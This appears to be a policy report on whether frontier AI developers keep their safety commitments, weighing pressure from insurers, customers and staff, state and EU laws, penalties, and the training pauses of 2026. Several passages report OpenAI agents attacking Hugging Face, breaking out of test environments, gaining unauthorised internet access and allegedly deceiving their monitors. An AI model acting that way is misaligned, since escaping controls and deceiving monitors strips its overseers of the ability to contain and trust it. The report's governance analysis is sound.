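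But insurers' incentives stop at the policy limit. If a loss is *X* and the limit is *L*, the insurer pays the smaller of the two:

*payment = min(X, L)*

If a policy pays out at most $50 million, a safeguard that reduces the damage from a disaster from $100 billion to $10 billion saves the insurer nothing. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve protection against ordinary accidents than against the extreme harms that safety frameworks are mainly about.

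### Which commitments customers can judge

The table gives a rough assessment of what customers can check and why they would care.

| Commitment | Can customers check it? | What they gain | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting customers' data | Partly, through contracts and audits | A lot | Demand it |
| Publishing test results | Yes, though they can't easily repeat the tests | Help in choosing a model | Read them, but seldom leave over a weak report |
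| Filtering dangerous requests | Yes, when the filter blocks them | Little, for most | Ask for exceptions |
| Limiting military or surveillance uses | They can read the terms, but not see how others use the model | Nothing, if they want the use; reassurance, for some others | Split |
| Securing model weights | Hardly | Little directly | Assume it is adequate |
| Reserving compute for safety research | No | Little that they would notice | Ignore it |
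| Pausing or delaying a model | They see a late launch, but not the reason | Often a worse product for a while | Try a rival's model |

Customers should therefore help most to sustain commitments that make a model more dependable for them. They do much less to protect promises about training and compute, because they can't see a breach and may benefit from it. Large buyers could check whether a developer had kept these promises by requiring outside audits in their contracts, as they often do for data security, but they would still need a reason to care about harm to other people. Until such audits are common, the developer's employees are best placed to notice a broken promise.

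## Whether staff protect safety commitments

The people who train frontier models are scarce, and a developer can't stay ahead for long without them. It can usually find another cloud company, at some cost, but a researcher who knows why the last training run failed takes that knowledge to the next employer. Researchers can also leave within weeks, while compute contracts run for years. Some researchers also know whether the company is keeping its promises. If enough researchers care about a safety commitment, they should be able to protect it from almost anyone.

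Staff can protect a safety commitment in three ways: they can leave together or threaten to, tell outsiders what they know, or stay and refuse to do work that would break the commitment. The most dramatic result came from a threat to leave OpenAI, but the staff who made it overruled directors whose legal duty was to its mission.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The directors gave few details and didn't cite a particular dispute about safety. Greg Brockman, the company's president and a co-founder, resigned the same day. Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed, and late on Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team.

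On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, and complained that the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board.

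*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that OpenAI had given its staff shares, which they had had few chances to sell. During the crisis over Altman's removal, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman's return, a sale of employees' shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024 at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million.

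Most employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. They may also have trusted him, resented a decision nobody had properly explained, or felt uncomfortable being among the few who hadn't signed. The signatures don't show which of these motives led people to sign. They are also poor evidence of what staff thought about safety commitments, because employees could sign the letter without taking a position on them.

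### Why the staff won

Resource dependence theory explains the result well. OpenAI could not have found another 700 people who knew its models and software. The employees normally depended on OpenAI for their salaries and shares, but Microsoft's offer sharply reduced that dependence over a single weekend. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but controlled almost nothing that the staff needed. Nobody found out how many employees would have gone to Microsoft, but the threat was credible enough for the board to give way.

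But the theory takes what people want as given. It would also have predicted a win for the same 700 employees if they had threatened to leave unless the board kept Altman out or gave the Superalignment team its promised chips. The constituencies model takes preferences as given too. The invented example in an earlier section assumed that staff wanted to keep a promise to halt training, and the promise scored −0.30. If the staff want to drop it, the score falls to −0.60. The more powerful the staff are, the more the prediction depends on what they are assumed to want, which neither model explains.

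Safety researchers also have less leverage than the whole workforce. The Superalignment team was small, and its work mattered much less to OpenAI's next product than that of the people who trained and ran the models. If a safety team resigns, the company can keep selling its products, and it loses the employees most likely to object. A threat to leave would be much stronger if the engineers who train the models joined in. Those engineers would need another employer willing to hire them and, harder still, would have to agree that the commitment was worth leaving their jobs for.

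### Employees who are also investors

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but not from a greater threat, the employees and technology suppliers to whom they gave shares or rights to future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profits, as shareholders do, but they can do the company far more damage than an ordinary shareholder could, because they can withhold labour or computing power to get those profits.

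An employee who receives only a salary should prefer a steady company, because extra profit doesn't raise the salary and a collapse ends it. Shares change that. Suppose a cautious plan would leave a company worth $100 billion for certain, while a bold plan has an equal chance of making it worth $300 billion or nothing. One employee expects $2 million in future salary if the company survives. A colleague expects the same salary and also owns 0.01% of the shares. On average, these invented employees would receive:

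| | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $2 million | $1 million |
| Salary and shares | $12 million | $16 million |

The first employee does better under the cautious plan and the second under the bold one. A real employee might still choose caution, since few people want to bet most of their wealth on a coin toss. But a skilled AI researcher can find another job quickly, so the risk of losing the salary is less frightening. Neither row includes harm to people outside the company.

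The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI. Its argument also concerned private companies whose staff couldn't easily sell their shares, and Anthropic is now public. Most of Jacob Coxon's former colleagues there became multimillionaires when it listed, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Employees who can sell their shares can afford to resign on principle, and those who have sold have less reason to worry about the share price. Those still waiting for full ownership of their shares have a reason to stay and say little. The listing could therefore make staff either more or less willing to defend a costly promise. Separately, their Class E shares give them a vote on a few questions.

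The chapter also suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. A board that has drifted from its mission may judge safety too generously, so the chapter suggests using an outside referee instead, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These share awards usually cover about three years, which is too short to reflect dangers that appear much later. Another proposal is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute everyone's holdings, including the employees'. The difficulty is finding investors who would accept a low return to protect the mission.

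### Staff who gave up money

Some employees have put safety ahead of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data), left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

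Coxon gave up a large sum at Anthropic that he could have had by waiting, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that in November he called the shares "blood money" but said he would keep them, and that after people ridiculed him he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations.

These cases show that owning shares doesn't stop everyone from objecting. But each resignation on principle may leave a workforce that is, on average, less inclined to object. Even people who don't care about money can want their company to race, as *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* argues (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in the summer of 2026, thinks the company selects for altruistic people. If they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good,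 they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromising on safety becomes easier to justify. He counts the removal of the promise to pause among these compromises.

Zarkesh also says that Anthropic's employees have a reason to go on distrusting OpenAI, because the more charitably they judge it, the harder it becomes to defend their own contribution to the race. He says he recognised how much of his own reasoning was motivated only after he left. He is one former employee, and he gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its recent sacrifices. But if he is right, paying staff entirely in cash wouldn't be enough to make them defend a commitment that slowed the company down.

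### The 2024 departures and the exit agreements

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His and Sutskever's departures didn't save the Superalignment team or its 20% compute pledge. About two weeks later, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. The board may have been responding to the criticism, but it was also preparing for a new model that OpenAI had just begun to train.

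Former employees had much clearer success with OpenAI's exit agreements, which put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company or refused to sign. The agreements were secret, but Vox published their terms on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. Altman said the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should not have existed. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

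The timing is good evidence that the disclosure caused OpenAI to withdraw the terms. They were the specific terms Vox had just published, and no other event that week explains the withdrawal. Unlike many complaints about safety, the disclosure came with documents, involved a problem anyone could understand, and asked for a fix that wouldn't delay a product. The withdrawal made later disclosures less risky, but it didn't commit OpenAI to doing anything safer.

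### The staff letter of July 2026

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At one early count it had 1,171 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories warned that AI could speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development.

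The letter didn't ask any employer to slow down or to keep an existing promise. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was good drafting, because people could sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. It also let the companies agree without giving anything up. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, and Altman said in an interview that developers might have to pace their progress. The letter is also hard to describe as pressure from staff on management, because a chief scientist and several founders signed it.

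The letter influenced how executives talked. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", and 394 of her colleagues signed the letter. In September Dario Amodei titled his essay on slowing down "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman repeated the phrase when he agreed.

It is less clear whether the letter affected what the companies did. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that developers had paused training partly in response, but she may have meant in response to the wider alarm rather than the letter. OpenAI had just discovered that its agents could break out of their test environment, which was reason enough to pause some training.

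### Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after four months at Anthropic and about three years in total at the two companies. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he had first raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race". In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

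Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His posts mainly revealed how frightened many of his colleagues were, and some of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

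Four days later Amodei published his essay, and he and Altman made their promises about outside evaluators. Coxon probably affected the timing, though he may not have caused all of this. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, reports that, after Coxon resigned, AI workers urged their executives to pause. At an employee meeting that week, Altman said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

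Other evidence suggests that the companies were already moving toward a slowdown. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that Amodei's essay didn't name Coxon and gave two other reasons for his change of mind: the attack on Hugging Face, and how quickly AI had advanced since mid-2026, partly because it was helping to build its successors. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Executives have an obvious reason not to say that a junior researcher forced them to act, but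 Coxon himself said that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between developers more likely.

Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team earlier, in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His post got about a million views in two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause the same month Sharma resigned. So a public resignation doesn't reliably protect a commitment, even when the person resigning worked on safeguards.

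Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's much larger audience partly to the growth in public anger about data centres since February. He adds that people may repeat a claim mainly because others are repeating it, so the size of the audience is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. The attention also drew in people with power over the companies. Within about two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Coxon himself had little left to withhold from Anthropic, so his best hope was to persuade someone else to act, as Frooman's scheme suggests. In November he told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down.

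Coxon wanted Anthropic to stop building AI that develops its own successors, and the companies promised much less than that in September. Anthropic came closer when it later decided to postpone its next training run. Its staff had been asking for more time, but the decision came more than two months after Coxon's resignation, when the company had just raised a great deal of money. Nobody has published evidence of how much the staff's requests mattered.

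### Staying and refusing

Some employees think they can do more by staying. The Irish Times reported that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff formed to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition, urged current employees to think about how to use their leverage.

The most direct way for staff to use their power is to refuse to do the work. If a developer's framework forbids releasing a model before certain tests, the engineers responsible can decline to release it until the tests are done. This works best when the commitment is precise, because a manager can otherwise reply that nobody has broken it. It also depends on colleagues who could take over the job refusing too. There is hardly any public evidence of staff at a frontier developer stopping a release like this, although a successful refusal might never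 become public if the manager simply agreed to wait.

An employee also has to know about the breach. Homewood and colleagues point out that staff on unrelated projects have limited visibility into whether the company is following its framework. They suggest showing employees a lightly redacted version of an outside reviewer's report under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could also learn from employees, who sometimes tell an auditor about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. But employees may censor themselves if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking.

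OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026, which made that fear more realistic. All three had worked on safety or alignment, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they denied this and said the company had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that someone at OpenAI had told him the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

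Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the three shared and what the rules said. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff. Korbak and colleagues wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hadn't happened by November, when the company announced that METR's researchers would evaluate its models. But evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, and an employee with evidence of a broken promise will be more willing to share it if the law protects them from dismissal.

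## Whether legal force makes commitments last

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has protected some of these employees since 1 January 2026. It also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have copied most of it, and the European Union has a broader law. A developer that quietly stops keeping a promise in its framework may now be breaking the law, but it can often avoid that by rewriting the promise first.

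### How a company's policy becomes a duty

The American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out largely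 on its own, or a model that evades human control.

The company also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It sends the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

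The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds the first mandatory outside audits of AI developers in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws now amount to a national standard because developers operate their models in all three states.

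The EU's AI Act bases its requirements on the risks models pose rather than on each company's own policy. Since August 2025 it has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give a copy to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to the company.

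| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| If the company changes its framework | Publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Records what changed and why, and tells the AI Office within five working days |
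| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
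| Whistleblower protection | Own section | No section | Own section | General EU directive |

### Which employees the laws protect

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or authority to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on the company's response.

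An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, to a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that employees can bring these suits themselves and recover their legal fees, whereas only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties.

An engineer who trains models and notices a skipped test may not count as a covered employee under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't mention disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleagues for speaking out or working with outsiders, SB 53 wouldn't obviously have helped them.

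### Room to write less

None of the three state laws limits how much risk a developer may take. If a company's framework says it will consider delaying a dangerous model, the company only has to consider it. The company can also change the framework without anyone's approval and without a good reason, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

These laws therefore mainly make it harder for a company to abandon a commitment silently. A company that ignores its framework risks one penalty for the breach and another for any misleading statement about it. If it rewords the promise or drops it openly, the law only requires it to explain the change, which at least gives staff, customers and legislators something to object to.

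Legal force may encourage weaker promises. A lawyer who reviews a draft framework will see each precise sentence as one the company could violate, and vague sentences as safer. The constituencies model predicts that vague commitments will outlive precise ones, and the risk of a lawsuit gives companies another reason to prefer vague commitments.

New York's version gives companies slightly less discretion, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The state may also add requirements later. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the law gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

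Illinois's auditors will check compliance, so they could approve a company that follows a weak framework. In the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports any material departures from the law and assesses whether the senior staff in charge of carrying it out have enough power to do so. These checks would help catch a developer that ignored its own strong framework. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

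EU law closes more of the gap, because a developer must reduce systemic risk even if its own framework demands very little, and the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can judge whether those criteria are adequate. The strength of these requirements therefore depends largely on how strict the AI Office is willing to be.

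SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic keep its limits on military use of Claude.

### Did developers rewrite their frameworks?

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It published an explanation that looks like the sort of justification the law requires, though it may not have needed to. In December 2025 it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company that does this can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the state is most likely to enforce, and weaken them later without changing that document. California could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is also a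 framework under SB 53, which defines the term broadly enough to include it.

California's SB 53 doesn't seem to have caused the rewrite. Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year, starting months before the law passed. But the new policy's risk reports resemble the summaries California now requires, so the law may have encouraged that improvement.

One company's revision is very little evidence, and the New York law and the Illinois audits hadn't started by the end of 2026. Researchers could learn more by scoring the frameworks again in 2027 and 2028 using Stelling and colleagues' criteria. If legal force makes companies promise less, precise clauses should start to disappear shortly before each new law takes effect.

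### The price of a violation

Late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty for one violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At that rate, the current maximum equals less than eight minutes' revenue, and the original maximum would have equaled 78 minutes' revenue.

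The EU calculates its maximum fine from the previous year's worldwide turnover. Three per cent of a year's sales is about 11 days' worth, but for a company growing as quickly as Anthropic, it is a smaller share of the current year's sales. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* puts the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. The table's 2026 total uses third-quarter revenue for the fourth quarter too, so it includes no growth between them.

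| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, based on 2025 sales | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU, based on 2026 sales | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever the expected penalty was smaller than the gain:

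*p × n × F < G*

Here *p* is the chance that the state proves its case, *n* the number of violations, *F* the penalty for each and *G* the gain. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue releases a model a month early, in breach of its framework, and this raises that month's revenue by 5%, or about $277 million. Suppose also that half is left after the cost of running the model, and that the state has an even chance of winning. These assumptions are invented. If each violation carried a $1 million penalty, a court would have to find about 277 of them before the breach stopped being profitable. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, but even one for each day of the month would bring the expected penalty to only $15 million.

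Under the EU's rules, a maximum fine based on 2025 sales would roughly equal the $138 million gain, so it would deter the company only if the fine were almost certain. If the fine were based on 2026 sales, a 10% chance of being fined would be enough.

Revenue overstates what a company can comfortably pay. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so a $1.5 billion fine would hurt. The calculation also leaves out the customers and staff who might leave, and the other states that might sue, after a court finds that a developer lied about its safety framework. A $1 million fine could therefore matter mostly because those groups would learn something they couldn't have found out themselves.

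### California's case against OpenAI

California has also taken a frontier developer to court over its safety practices, but under older laws. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a wrong that affects a whole community. Press reports of the suit don't mention SB 53.

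SB 53 may simply be a poor fit for the attack. The attack isn't known to have injured anyone or done $1 billion of damage, which rules out most of the law's categories of critical safety incident. The Assembly committee noted that late amendments had limited some of those categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them, so he might have been able to use that category.

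The older laws also allow California to ask for much more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it also wants a court order requiring the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. OpenAI couldn't rewrite such an order the way it can rewrite its own framework. The order would be among the most durable safety obligations any developer has, along with the terms that two attorneys general obtained during OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

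The size of the fines would depend on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled. If that number were a million, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

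OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major developer had identified. He cited the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. OpenAI made at least some of these changes before Bonta sued, so the suit can't have caused those, though the threat of legal action may have contributed. No court has ruled on the claims.

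California had financial reasons not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026. Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. In Emerson's terms, the state's dependence on this money should give the developers some power over it, but that didn't prevent the suit.

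### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

Federal and European officials have mostly asked questions so far. In September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and the European Commission has made information requests. Neither step means officials have found a violation.

The Federal Trade Commission has long sued companies that break their own privacy policies, on the grounds that they deceived their customers. It could treat a broken safety framework the same way. This approach has the same weakness as the state laws, because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The European Commission has more tools. For example, it can fine a developer that gives incorrect answers to a formal request under the AI Act, even if the developer's models comply.

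### An order outside any framework

Governments can also stop a model without relying on the developer's promises. In June 2026 a US export-control order suspended two Anthropic models. The order didn't depend on Anthropic crossing a threshold in its own policy or breaking one of the state laws. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order that month setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

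A developer can replace a cloud company, at a cost, but it can't find another government to lift an export restriction. In resource dependence theory, that makes the state one of the most powerful stakeholders. But this power isn't tied to safety commitments, so an export order could stop a developer that had kept all of its commitments and spare one that had broken several. A few months earlier, the same administration had punished Anthropic in the dispute over its limits on military use, so Anthropic had little reason to expect better treatment for keeping its commitments.

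### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

There is some reason for pessimism about the new accord. The companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024 met, on average, only 53% of the indicators that Wang and colleagues used to check compliance. The new accord at least calls for an auditor, who could notice a broken promise that the public can't see. But a company can choose a friendly auditor or limit what the auditor examines, and the accord has no equivalent of Illinois's legal ban on financial ties between companies and their auditors.

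The accord could gain legal force indirectly. Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state accepts as equivalent. A developer that chooses this route and fails to meet the federal standard breaks Illinois law. If federal officials turned the accord into guidance with audits and incident reporting as strict as Illinois's, companies that chose this route would have to follow it. Until then, a company that ignored the accord would risk little beyond displeasing Trump, and a later president might not object.

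### Why developers ask for rules

Some developers have asked for legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Companies have also asked governments to make safety testing compulsory.

The charitable explanation is that they want a way out of the race. In the game described earlier, racing gains a developer 1 whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty slightly above 1 would make restraint the better choice. The same penalty would deter the rival that thinks the danger is small and gets 4.5 when both race. That rival would know that the other developer would hold back, so it would compare 4 from restraint with slightly less than 4 from racing. The law wouldn't have to change anyone's opinion about the danger, but the penalty would have to exceed what a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. A $1 million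 penalty would be far too small if being first is worth billions of dollars.

The less charitable explanation is that developers want to write the rules before others do. They already publish frameworks, so a duty to publish one would require little extra work. Latham & Watkins expects developers that comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments to meet most of the Illinois law. A single national law could also replace stricter state laws. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from SB 315, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they meet conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. A company that wanted this protection could truthfully say it supported safety legislation.

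The history of the state laws gives this second explanation some support. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York weakened the RAISE Act after pressure from the technology industry. But the industry includes investors and companies that never asked for regulation, so this doesn't prove that the developers calling for rules were insincere. The laws are also a poor way to keep out small competitors, because their most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

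A company can have both motives. It may sincerely want a law that stops everyone from racing and still prefer the version that burdens it least. The specific provisions it asks for are better evidence of its main motive than its general support for regulation. A company that mainly wanted to escape competitive pressure should favour minimum safeguards, independent audits and fines large enough to deter its rivals, even though these would bind it too. One that mainly wanted favourable rules would be more likely to ask for publication duties, low penalties and protection from lawsuits.

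## Where the two models fail for mission-driven developers

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work on their most capable models. No court or regulator had ordered them to, and there is no public record of an investor, supplier or customer asking them to. These decisions are hard to explain with resource dependence theory or the strategic constituencies model, which attribute a company's choices mainly to what its stakeholders want and can do to it.

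Theorists built both models for ordinary organisations. The models assume that an organisation wants above all to survive and grow. They also assume that its stakeholders already have settled preferences, can observe what they are judging, and have only one role each, and that the stakeholders who matter control something the organisation needs. A mission-driven developer, whose charter or legal form places a public purpose beside or above profit, can depart from all of these assumptions.

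### What the companies stopped

| Company and date (2026) | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its next model, Astra | New monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers |
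| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Better alignment and security | None published |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | None published |
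| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Protection of model weights, and better alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of a new frontier model to develop stronger ones, for 14 days after training | Time to study the model first | None published |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied its August pause in AI training to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" hacking threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. Smaller training runs and work on existing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The 20% compute figure for monitoring comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which also reported that Anthropic saw no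 need to slow down. By the end of the month, Anthropic had announced its own pause, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

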